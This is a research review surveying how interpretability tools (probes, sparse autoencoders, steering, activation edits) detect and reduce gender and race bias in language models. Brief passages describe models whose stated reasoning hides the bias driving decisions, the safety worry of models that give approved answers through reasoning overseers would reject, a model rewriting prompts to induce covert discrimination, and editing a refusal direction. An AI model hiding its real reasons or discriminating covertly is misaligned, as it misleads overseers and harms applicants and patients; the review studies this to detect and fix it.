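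Many explanation methods also have a technical limit, because they approximate a model from how its outputs respond to different inputs, without access to its internals. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that such methods can't reliably certify that the model itself is fair. Access to internals removes this particular obstacle.

### Debiasing that retraining can undo

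In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) reversed the usual experiment by reducing a model's bias on a task and then examining how its representations had changed. Goldfarb-Tarrant had experience with bias measures, and Belinkov had experience with interpretability.

Their main models were versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained to predict professions from biographies or to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They debiased the training data in several ways. For the biographies, scrubbing removed first names and gendered words, subsampling discarded examples until each profession had equal numbers of women and men, and oversampling repeated examples to reach the same balance.

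To measure how easily gender could be extracted, they used Voita and Titov's method of counting the bits needed to encode the labels, with a probe trained on growing portions of the data. Compression is the ratio

compression = bits needed without the representations / bits needed with them

so a compression of 4 means that the representations cut the cost of encoding gender to a quarter.

They then froze each language model and trained a new final layer on the original, unbalanced data. If the debiasing changed only the final layer, the bias should return. The table gives the correlation between a profession's true-positive-rate gap and its share of women, before and after this retraining.

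| Training data | Compression | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling seemed to work best, but most of the bias returned with the new final layer. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. Compression had hardly fallen after subsampling, which was a sign that the debiasing was superficial. A developer who reuses the language model for another task could therefore bring the bias back, though one who keeps the whole system unchanged would still benefit from the lower measured bias.

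Compression ranked the models less well. Scrubbing lowered compression far more than subsampling did, but the two models had almost the same correlation after retraining. A RoBERTa model with random weights had a compression of 5.61, higher than the model trained on the original biographies, although it could not have learned any stereotypes. The biographies contain pronouns and other gendered words, so even an untrained network passes on information about gender.

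On the pronoun task, compression accounted for 82% of the variation in bias before retraining and 71% afterwards. A version of WEAT adapted to language models accounted for 25% before and less than 1% afterwards. The high figures for compression largely reflect the difference between two groups of models. Those trained with added gender-swapped sentences had a compression of about 1.5 and a bias of 2.3 to 2.4 points, while the others had a compression of about 2 and a bias of 6.6 to 7.3 points. Compression separates these two groups, but that doesn't show how well it would rank models with similar training. On the biographies, it accounted for 5% of the variation in the correlation in the table before retraining and 30% afterwards.

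Another of their experiments suggests that fair decisions do not require debiased representations. They trained only a final layer on the subsampled biographies, leaving RoBERTa's representations unchanged, and the correlation was just 0.15.

### Equal outputs with unequal internals

The retraining experiment also supports a reply to the objection. An output test covers a system as it is now, while an internal measure may warn of bias that appears after someone changes the system. Fuentes and Mueller found that competence scores differed inside the model even where its answers hardly did, and they suggest that fine-tuning or adversarial prompts could make such differences appear in the answers.

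*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) examines several open models' decisions on pairs of mortgage applications with the same financial details but names associated with different races. The decisions were similar for both groups, but the difference between their representations grew from layer to layer, and comparisons of names within one race could not explain the growth. Pushing the representations towards one group changed the decisions, while pushing them the other way had little effect. Racial information inside the models can therefore alter a decision when the representations are manipulated. It apparently did not do so on ordinary applications, so whether it poses a risk depends on what else could activate it.

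A model's representations can affect people without passing through its written output. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) notes that image search and hiring tools directly use the representations of models that process both images and text. Given ambiguous images, the models it studied sometimes associated an occupation such as babysitter with women internally but answered "male". A search tool might inherit this association, and a test of the written answers would miss it. An auditor could still find it by testing the search tool's results.

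A mismatch between internals and outputs is consistent with both sides of the argument, because it means that output tests can miss internal differences and that internal differences can be poor predictors of outputs. To show that an internal measure gives useful warnings, researchers have to use it to predict which systems will later treat people unequally and then check, as Orgad and colleagues did by retraining the final layer. Researchers can also connect internals with decisions by removing race and gender directions from models that screen job applicants.

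### Comparisons on current language models

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the objection. Association scores predict unequal decisions poorly, though reducing associations sometimes makes decisions slightly fairer. Much of this work uses "intrinsic" to describe the probabilities a model gives to words before anyone adapts it to a task. These probabilities are outputs, so those studies test the link between associations and decisions without examining representations.

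The strongest result for the other side comes from *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apple researchers. They measured how much more often a model chose each of 40 occupations when a sentence contained "he" instead of "she", first from the model's word probabilities and then from its answers to multiple-choice prompts. The correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.94 in all four models. It was weaker for some other attributes, including nationality (0.42) and sexual orientation (0.47).

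A high correlation here means that the same occupations are biased in the same direction, even if the bias shrinks. When the researchers switched to prompts, the average bias in Llama 3 70B fell from 22.0% to 9.9%, but the correlation was still 0.94. Both scores come from the same sentences and use the same formula, so they are more likely to agree than an association and a loan decision are.

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tested whether reducing an association changes decisions. They trained three models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who has trouble repaying a loan. They then fine-tuned the models to predict people's income, employment or credit risk from written descriptions. The stereotype gap in the table is the average difference between the two answers' probabilities.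 The parity gap is the difference between the shares of women and men who receive a positive prediction.

| Model | Stereotype gap, before | After | Income parity gap, before | After | Credit parity gap, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.560 | 0.059 | 0.308 | 0.303 | 0.050 | 0.118 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.614 | 0.092 | 0.313 | 0.303 | 0.107 | 0.078 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 | 0.029 | 0.342 | 0.331 | 0.138 | 0.070 |

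The training removed at least 85% of the stereotype gap in every model but only 2% to 3% of the income parity gap. On the credit task, the parity gap roughly halved in Phi-3 and more than doubled in Llama. Across all tasks and three fairness measures, 23 of 27 comparisons improved. The improvements in statistical parity and equal error rates were statistically significant, but the improvement in equal accuracy was not (p = 0.089). Arzaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown a direct relationship between the size of the stereotype and the fairness of the decisions. They did not give comparison models similar training on unrelated text, so some of the change may come from the extra training itself.

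*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, August 2026) reported a larger mismatch in eight commercial and open models. The study used Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. For each surname, each model divided 100 points among possible levels of status. It then scored fictional candidates with the same qualifications but different surnames for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid.

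Seven of the eight models gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones, with differences from 7 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. In five models, including Gemini, the effect of surnames on decisions was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Only Llama 4 Maverick's decisions detectably favored elite surnames, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, although its association between elite surnames and high status was among the weakest.

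Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.201 (p = 0.633). With so few models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the results within individual models are better evidence. They show that a strong association can have little effect on a model's decisions when the model has relevant qualifications to judge. X did not measure the association from the models' activations, so a direct internal measure might predict decisions better.

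## Sparse autoencoder features and social bias

Probes and erasure methods require researchers to choose an attribute in advance and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many, needs no such labels. Researchers can look through the features that influence a decision and may find gender or race among them without searching for either. Since 2024 they have tried this on a small classifier of biographies, a commercial chatbot and models that read hospital notes. The features have often revealed a link between a group and a stereotype, but removing the features has worked better in simple tasks than in realistic ones.

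### How an SAE splits up an activation

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. An SAE approximates an activation vector x as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Here v₁ is the direction of the first feature, f₁ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant vector. These SAEs had 64 times as many features as x has entries, but most features are inactive on any given word. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, computes a feature's activity with learned weights wᵢ and a learned constant cᵢ:

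fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × sum of all feature activities

The second term penalizes every active feature, so the SAE learns to represent each activation with only a few of them. The error term is the part of the activation that the features don't capture, which was 1% to 15% of the variance in Marks and colleagues' SAEs.

Suppose that when a model reads a nurse's biography, one of its activations equals 3 times a direction for female pronouns, plus 2 times a direction for nursing, plus a small error. Switching off the female-pronoun feature subtracts 3 times its direction and leaves the other terms unchanged. Turning the feature up, which researchers call steering, adds a further multiple of the same direction.

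SAE features come without labels, so a person or a language model labels a feature by reading the passages where it is most active, and sometimes also by checking which words become less likely when the feature is removed. Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers with an interest in AI safety to rate how interpretable features and neurons were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8 and randomly chosen neurons 32.6. Among those that mattered most for classifying biographies, features averaged 81.5 and neurons 36.0.

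A feature's label can still mislead when the model reads a different kind of text. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found that a feature described in a public catalogue as references to vehicle maintenance and repairs was active on mentions of heart valve replacements in hospital records. Before relying on feature labels, they had a language model write new ones from clinical notes.

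### A classifier that learned gender instead of profession

Marks and colleagues took biographies of professors and nurses from Bias in Bios, the dataset that Ravfogel and colleagues had used to test iterative nullspace projection. In their training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier trained on it could do equally well by learning gender or profession. They tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It predicted gender with 87.4% accuracy and profession with only 61.9%, so it had mostly learned gender.

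Linear erasure is no help with such training data. Gender and profession are the same label there, so hiding one also hides the other. Marks and colleagues instead used a method they call SHIFT:

1. Estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies. This produced 67 features.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to profession.
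3. Switch off the irrelevant features inside the language model.
4. If necessary, retrain the final classifier on the same training biographies.

The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant. They removed one of these because it was active on words about women in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept a feature that was active on "RN" and "nurse". The table shows accuracy on the balanced set. Its last column gives profession accuracy for whichever of the four groups had the lowest.

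| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons switched off | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining did about as well as training on balanced data, without using any labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors. Removing neurons instead of sparse autoencoder features worked much worse, even though the researchers used the balanced set's gender labels to choose the neurons. They couldn't choose neurons by interpreting what each one represented, because almost none were interpretable.

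Retraining the final classifier also did not bring the gender bias back. In the earlier experiments by Belrose, Orgad and their colleagues, much of the bias returned after this step. In this experiment, the features stayed off inside the language model, which probably left the new classifier with little gender information to use.

The evidence comes from one small model and one pair of professions. The features were also unusually easy to judge, because many simply detected gendered pronouns and names left in the biographies. An SAE may have no clear feature for a rarer concept. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) develops specialised SAEs for such concepts and applies them to the same kind of biography classifier.

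### Why safety researchers used a gender-bias task

Marks explained the purpose in an April 2024 forum post, *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*. Safety researchers worry that a future model could give answers its human evaluators approve of but arrive at them in a way they would reject. If people cannot tell a good model from a bad one by its answers, they have to look at how the model produces those answers.

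The biographies are a small version of this problem with a known answer. A gender classifier and a profession classifier agree on every male professor and every female nurse, and researchers can use the balanced data afterwards to check whether an intervention worked. Gender was thus a convenient example of a signal the developer did not intend. Marks called SHIFT the strongest proof of concept yet for using interpretability to reduce existential risk.

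One commenter objected that the researchers had interpreted the features using general text, which presumably includes male nurses and female professors. The method therefore did use unlabelled examples that separate gender from profession. Marks replied that the training biographies alone would probably have been enough to recognise a feature for female pronouns.

Marks expected human judgment of features to fail on harder problems. A person can easily tell a feature for female pronouns from one for nursing, but might be unable to tell a feature for "true" from one for "true according to smart humans", which is closer to the case that worries safety researchers.

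### Steering a commercial chatbot

In October 2024, *Evaluating feature steering* tested whether adjusting features could reduce social bias in Anthropic's chatbot Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers chose 29 features from millions, with labels about subjects such as gender roles, ageism, racism, political ideology and neutrality. They measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that covers nine kinds of social bias. They checked the model's abilities with one test of general knowledge and one of biomedical knowledge.

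The steering factor sets how much of a feature's direction the researchers add to the activations. They tried factors from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, test scores held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

Durmus and colleagues steered a model with a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" and gave it a sentence about a nurse to complete. Without steering, the model offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At a steering factor of 5, it gave one ending with "she" and added that women have historically dominated nursing. At 12, it produced rambling text about men in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence.

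Even inside the usable range, a feature's label was a poor guide to its effect. Turning up the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The feature is active in discussions of gender bias, and Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model overemphasise gender. A feature about opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while one about immigrants taking jobs increased them by only 3.9%.

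Two more general features did better. Turning the "multiple perspectives" feature up to 5 reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% with no loss of accuracy on BBQ, though the overall bias score fell by only about 3%. A neutrality feature also tended to reduce bias in all nine categories, with a small loss of accuracy. Because the researchers tested 29 features against 11 kinds of social and political bias, some side effects would appear by chance, especially since they estimated each answer's probability from ten samples. The neutrality feature's reduction across all nine categories is less likely to be due to chance.

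### Race in hospital notes

Ahsan and Wallace looked for racial associations in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They trained a linear probe to predict whether hospital patients were Black or white from the SAE features of their notes, although only 4.3% of the notes stated the patient's race. In both models, the most predictive feature was one for "African-American", which was also active on words about cocaine, incarceration and gunshot wounds.

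To test whether this feature affects the output, the researchers turned it up while the two models read 500 hospital notes and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. As intended, the models also described the patient as Black, in 100% of the smaller model's answers and 78% of the larger's, but race did not appear as a reason in any of their explanations. Turning up a feature for white patients lowered the share of "yes" answers by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger.

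These results do not isolate the effect of race. Since the feature is also active on text about gunshot wounds and incarceration, turning it up may add an idea of violence as well as a racial identity. The comparison with white patients is also uneven, because for them Ahsan and Wallace had to use features from later layers and steered the larger model 15 times as strongly.

They then asked the models to invent patients with a given condition and measured the share who were Black. In one version they switched off the race feature, and in another they added an instruction to avoid stereotyped demographics.

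| Condition | Model | Original | With instruction | Feature off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Switching off the feature worked better than the instruction in all three cases. But this task requires the model to name a race, and switching off a feature for "African-American" may simply suppress those words, as happened when Hu and colleagues reversed race neurons.

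The more realistic tasks used notes that were identical except for the patient's stated race. The models had to judge whether the patient was at risk of a condition, or whether to give pain medication to a patient who needed it. The table shows the published differences converted to odds ratios. A value of 1.20 means the odds of "yes" were 20% higher for a Black patient than for a white one.

| Question | Model | Original | Race features off |
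|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 1.16 | No change |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Pain medication | 2B | 1.19 | No change |
| Pain medication | 9B | 0.82 | No change |

Switching off all seven race features in the smaller model, or all nine in the larger, had almost no effect, even when done in five layers at once. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the racial difference in four of the five cases. In the fifth, cocaine abuse, it overcorrected and made "yes" more likely for white patients.

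Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in longer notes, information about race is spread across many features and mixed with clinical concepts. If so, removing every feature that carries race would also remove medical information the model needs. Someone would also have to decide whether each clinical feature was a proxy for race, which the SAE was supposed to show.

### Removing stereotypes while keeping recognition

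A model may need to recognise that a name is common among Hispanic women, for example when translating a text, without assuming that Hispanic women are housekeepers. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (December 2025), Shan and Mueller tested whether they could remove such stereotypes from a model without impairing its ability to recognise demographic groups. They had Gemma-2-9B assign a race or gender to each name in lists of names, and a race, gender or level of education to each profession in lists of 41 professions.

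The tests on names measured accuracy. The tests on professions measured how far the model's answers departed from an even split between groups or, for education, from US employment statistics. The gender score is 0 if the model assigns a profession equally often to women and men, and 1 if it always chooses the same gender. The race score, which covers four groups, can reach 2.

They ranked the features by attribution, which estimates how much a feature contributes to the probability of the model's answer, and by correlation, which measures how closely a feature's activity tracks the presence of a group. They switched off the top 100 features per layer from either ranking, only those in both, or those found only by attribution. The race and gender features in the table come from the name tasks, and the education features from the education task.

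| Features off | Race: bias | Race: names correct | Gender: bias | Gender: names correct | Education: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | 94.9% | 0.686 | 87.3% | 1.692 |
| Attribution | 0.599 | 92.9% | 0.644 | 88.0% | 2.969 |
| Correlation | 1.125 | 95.2% | 0.656 | 87.5% | 1.172 |
| In both rankings | 1.784 | 95.1% | 0.688 | 87.5% | 1.600 |
| Attribution only | 0.615 | 93.1% | 0.638 | 88.1% | 2.872 |

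Attribution reduced racial bias by 34% but lowered accuracy on names by two points. It reduced gender bias by 6% with no loss of accuracy. It failed badly on education because the model began to answer "Bachelor" for most professions, including for all teachers. Correlation reduced education bias by 31% but increased racial bias by 24%. Results also varied by profession, with racial bias falling sharply for sheriffs and engineers but rising for janitors and carpenters.

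Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and recognition depend on independent mechanisms, but their result for race is too fragile to support this. When they asked the model to write the group before the word instead of after it, removing race features lowered accuracy on names and increased racial bias. A mechanism that produces racial stereotypes in general should not depend on the order of two words in a list.

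The gender result has better support from a second test. Winogender, the set of pronoun sentences that Vig and colleagues also used, includes 240 in which the correct answer goes against a stereotype. Switching off attribution features from the gender and profession task raised accuracy on these from 69.6% to 79.6%. Accuracy on the other 480 sentences, calculated from the published totals, fell from about 83.0% to 82.3%. A model that relies less on stereotypes should show this pattern. However, all four sets of features gave nearly the same improvement, and Shan and Mueller did not report a comparison with random features.

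The features are also hard to connect with bias. The paper's examples of top attribution features are active on dates, numbers, program code and scientific terms. The paper interprets these as signs of formal language that the model associates with competence and therefore with certain groups. A simpler possibility is that such features help the model write a formatted list. Switching off attribution features raised the perplexity of the lists by 30% on average, but by only 3.4% for the race features in the table.

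Either way, these results are a problem for SHIFT. A person who read the labels would have removed the features that track race, although removing them made racial bias worse, and would probably have kept the features for dates and code, whose removal reduced it.

### Whether simpler methods would do

Marks and colleagues did not compare SHIFT with deleting names and pronouns from the biographies, although a person who has read 55 features about gender would know enough to try this. SHIFT might still do better, since De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that deletion leaves large gaps in some occupations, but without the comparison it is unclear how much the SAE adds.

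Prompting takes even fewer resources, since it doesn't require training an SAE or access to a model's activations. Durmus and colleagues compared it with steering on political questions. When instructed to generally oppose abortion, the model gave anti-abortion answers 83% of the time, compared with 46.5% when instructed to have mixed feelings. Instructions about abortion also changed its answers about immigration, so prompting has side effects too. They found neither method clearly better, and they did not report a similar comparison for social bias on BBQ.

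However, an instruction helps only against a bias that someone already suspects. SAEs have a clearer advantage in finding associations nobody has thought to test, such as the one between race and cocaine in hospital notes. In a 2025 paper that Ahsan and Wallace cite, Kenny Peng and others recommend using SAEs to discover unknown concepts rather than to act on known ones.

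## Removing race and gender directions from models that screen job applicants

People already suspect race and gender discrimination in hiring, so researchers can look for the directions behind it without searching through thousands of SAE features. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this in language models that decide which applicants to interview. Samuel Marks, of Anthropic, had led the work on SHIFT, and Adam Karvonen was an independent researcher. Both came to this fairness study from safety-motivated interpretability. Their main finding was that written instructions against bias stopped working when the hiring task became more realistic, but an edit to the models' activations kept working.

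### Bias that appears with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks used 111 real résumés from information technology. They gave each one names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman, then asked a model whether to interview the candidate. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between two groups, in percentage points. Qualifications were identical across groups, so they cannot explain a gap.

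Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another, from an earlier Anthropic study, prohibited discrimination both for and against historically disadvantaged groups. A third told the model to check for requirements that needlessly exclude protected groups, and the fourth set out principles of equal opportunity at length. The main results are averages over all four.

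With a simple prompt, the racial gap stayed below about two points. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, locations and text from its public culture page. The companies they used were Meta, General Motors and Palantir. In some prompts, they also instructed the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

Adding Meta's page to the prompt raised the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest average gap was 12 points, and some combinations of model, context and instruction reached 15. Whenever the added details produced a gap, it favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The commercial models still had gaps of similar size with everything about diversity deleted from Meta's page.

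The commercial models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. When the prompt included Meta's page, asking for a short explanation before the answer removed the gap, but the gap came back when the researchers added the top-10% rule. They searched the explanations by keyword and with GPT-4o and found no mention of race or gender. They also checked 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed. In one case, it accepted "Tamika Williams" because her government experience would transfer to the private sector, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military.

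The realistic prompts still differed from real hiring because, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge, they described the job in a single line and gave no detailed requirements. A model with few criteria for judging a candidate may rely more on minor cues, so the gaps might be smaller with a full job description.

### Moving activations to the midpoint

The intervention needs examples of each group. Karvonen and Marks took them from the same earlier Anthropic study, which had a language model write 116 short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending. They then did the following at every layer:

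1. **Average the activations.** Run the model on scenarios about each group and average the activations over all tokens. For race, this gives one mean vector for Black people, r₊, and one for White people, r₋.
2. **Find the direction.** Subtract one mean from the other and divide each entry by its standard deviation σ, plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Then rescale the result to length 1:

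   d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + 0.0001), u = d / |d|

3. **Find the midpoint.** Calculate how far each mean lies along u and take the average:

   b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

4. **Edit the model while it runs.** Move every activation v to the midpoint along u:

   new v = v − (v · u − b) u

The model gets the same correction for gender, and both corrections apply to every token.

Suppose the model's activations average 14 along the race direction for scenarios about Black people and 10 for scenarios about White people. The edit moves each applicant's activation to the midpoint, 12, along that direction. It subtracts 3 from an activation at 15 and adds 3 to one at 9. Everything at right angles to the race direction stays the same.

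A simpler method is to set the position along the direction to zero. In this example, that would move both applicants to 0, far below either group's average, and the model's later layers may never have received activations there during training. Karvonen and Marks found that zeroing worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They suggest that Gemma-3 is more sensitive because its activations are unusually large.

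The midpoint method adapts affine concept editing, which Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, developed to control whether a chat model refuses a request. They argue that zero is not a natural neutral point, because typical activations can lie far from it. Their formula is

new v = v − (part of v along r) + (part of r₋ along r) + αr

where r₊ and r₋ are now the mean activations for refusing and complying, and r is the difference between them. Setting α to 0 moves every activation to the average for complying, and setting it to 1 moves it to the average for refusing. In one recurrent network, zeroing the direction produced strings of meaningless characters, while affine editing produced coherent text. Race has no equivalent of "not refusing", so the halfway point, α = ½, is a reasonable choice.

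The edit does not guarantee linear guardedness, which requires the two groups to have equal means. Dividing by σ usually gives u a different direction from r₊ − r₋, so moving activations along u leaves some of that difference in place. LEACE would remove all of it, but Karvonen and Marks point out that such methods were mostly built for one labeled summary vector per text. A chat model computes a vector for every token, and there are often no labels showing which tokens carry information about race.

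### Results on four open models

Karvonen and Marks could edit only open models, because they had no access to the activations of GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. In the four open models, the intervention usually reduced the gaps to less than one point and always to less than 2.5. This held with Meta's culture page and with General Motors' page combined with the top-10% rule.

Removing the race direction also worked when the résumé contained no name. The researchers instead listed membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges, and removing the race direction learned from the scenarios eliminated most of the difference. A college also suggests prestige and region, so race may not explain the whole gap, but this result is evidence that it explains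 much of it.

The table shows the intervention's side effects. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | MMLU, before | After | Interview rate, simple test, before | After | Interview rate, realistic test, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 86.9% | 85.5% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 94.9% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
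| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 92.8% | 94.6% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 85.6% | 84.9% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The edit barely reduced general knowledge in two models but reduced it noticeably in Gemma-3 12B. That model's interview rate in the realistic test also rose by 13.5 points. This increase is too large to come mainly from correcting bias, which is how Karvonen and Marks explain such changes. Closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower group to the level of the higher one would increase the overall rate by only six points. The edit probably changed how Gemma-3 12B evaluates candidates in general.

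High interview rates may also help explain why the simple test showed so little bias. Gemma-2 27B accepted 95% of candidates in that test, which left little room for it to treat groups differently. Adding a culture page made the task more realistic, but it also made the models more selective. A simple prompt that produced a 50% interview rate would help separate the two effects.

### Race subspaces that fail on a new prompt

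A few months earlier, Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with a related method. They had two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, decide on short invented applications for university places and jobs. Names suggested that an applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White. Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names, the opposite of the bias that Karvonen and Marks found. Telling Gemma not to discriminate made its hiring decisions more unequal, and several other instructions made it reject everyone.

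Instead of comparing averages, Nguyen and Tan trained a subspace, a set of directions, to carry race. They ran the model on two applications and replaced the part of one representation inside the subspace with the corresponding part of the other:

new h = (part of h₁ outside the subspace) + (part of h₂ inside it)

Training adjusted the subspace to make the model's decision match the one it would make if the first application had the second applicant's name. In Gemma, the two decisions agreed in up to 85% of test cases. The best subspace for reducing bias had 500 of the representation's 2,048 dimensions, so it probably encoded a lot of information besides race.

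To reduce bias, they either replaced the values in the subspace with their average over all races or set them to zero. Their bias score is 0 if each application gets the same decision whatever the race, and 50 if two races are always accepted and two always rejected. The table shows Gemma's scores, with the percentage-point change in its overall acceptance rate in brackets.

| Task | Original | Race averaged | Race zeroed | Random subspace zeroed |
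|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 (+5) | 2.6 (+8) | 0 (−55) |
| Hiring | 8.6 | 5.3 (+2) | 0 (−64) | 0 (−64) |
| Hiring, subspace from admissions | 7.3 | 2.7 (+4) | 12.2 (−56) | 4.0 (+6) |
| Admissions as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 (−37) | 0 (−41) | 6.5 (+23) |
| Admissions with race stated | 22.3 | 4.8 (+21) | 28.9 (−2) | 23.0 (−5) |

Averaging the model's representation of race cut the bias score by 57% for admissions and 38% for hiring. Setting that representation to zero made Gemma reject every job applicant. This produced a perfect bias score but made the model useless for hiring, which is further evidence that zero is a poor neutral point.

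The last three rows test the admissions subspace in new settings. Rewriting an application as a bulleted list broke the method. Averaging then cut the acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. The subspace seems to transfer better to hiring, but zeroing a random subspace achieved much of the same reduction in bias. When the application stated race, Gemma accepted 19% of White applicants and at least 57% of every other group. Averaging the race subspace corrected this, but so did averaging the entire representation, so isolating the subspace added little. In Llama, the method reduced bias in admissions but not in hiring.

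Karvonen and Marks knew of these results and deliberately tested their directions on prompts unlike the scenarios used to derive them. Their directions transferred better, which could have several causes. They used larger models, corrected every layer instead of one, and removed only one direction per attribute. They also averaged over many kinds of scenario, whereas a subspace trained on one template can fit that template's quirks. Neither study varied these choices one at a time, so it is unclear which matters.

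### Follow-up work in 2026

The study's behavioural findings have held up fairly well. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used the résumé data to search seven models for biases that do not appear in their reasoning. Every model had at least one such bias, of about three to five points, in favour of Black or female candidates. But in some versions of the test, race or gender appeared in the models' reasoning often enough that the researchers excluded those results. Some versions added explicit markers such as "male Director", which make such mentions more likely. The complete absence of mentions in Karvonen and Marks's study may therefore depend on signalling race and gender discreetly.

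*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), a much larger audit, found smaller gaps. It gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was Black or White. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favored White candidates by 2.1 points. None of the later models significantly favored White candidates, and nine significantly favored Black candidates, by up to 3.0 points. Most of the later models also favored women, by up to 5.8 points. The prompts named the company but included no culture page or top-10% rule.

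*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested how 18 models responded to subtle sociocultural details in anonymised résumés. It found that asking the models for a rationale tended to increase bias rather than reduce it, with large differences between models.

The direction of the bias can also change. In the mortgage study *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Gemma-3 12B approved about 27% of applicants with Black names and about the same share of those with White names. A second language model then rewrote the instructions to create a gap without mentioning race. Its most effective version told Gemma to favor applicants whose "social credibility", including their name, resembled that of past successful borrowers. Gemma then approved 38% of applicants with White names and 10% of those with Black names. An employer's wording could have a similar effect, and nobody has yet tested whether the midpoint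 edit would prevent it.

There is less evidence about the edit itself. The 2026 hiring studies, including Fuentes and Mueller's, mostly reused the same résumés and task. The closest test of the edit outside hiring is *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), which removed a gender direction from language models that make recommendations. The models' internal sensitivity to gender fell in all three conditions, but the differences between men's and women's recommendations did not fall correspondingly. Employers therefore can't assume that the good results from hiring apply to another system.

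Researchers have also used similar edits to audit models rather than repair them. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) replace an activation's position along a gender or race direction with a series of new values and record how the decision changes. They tried this on simulated court cases, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. The models' decisions often depended strongly on the direction, even where changing words in the input had shown little bias. As with other steering experiments, an ordinary application may never cause such a change inside the model. Cyberey and colleagues partly answer this concern with a different set of input changes, which revealed bias that their original output test had missed.

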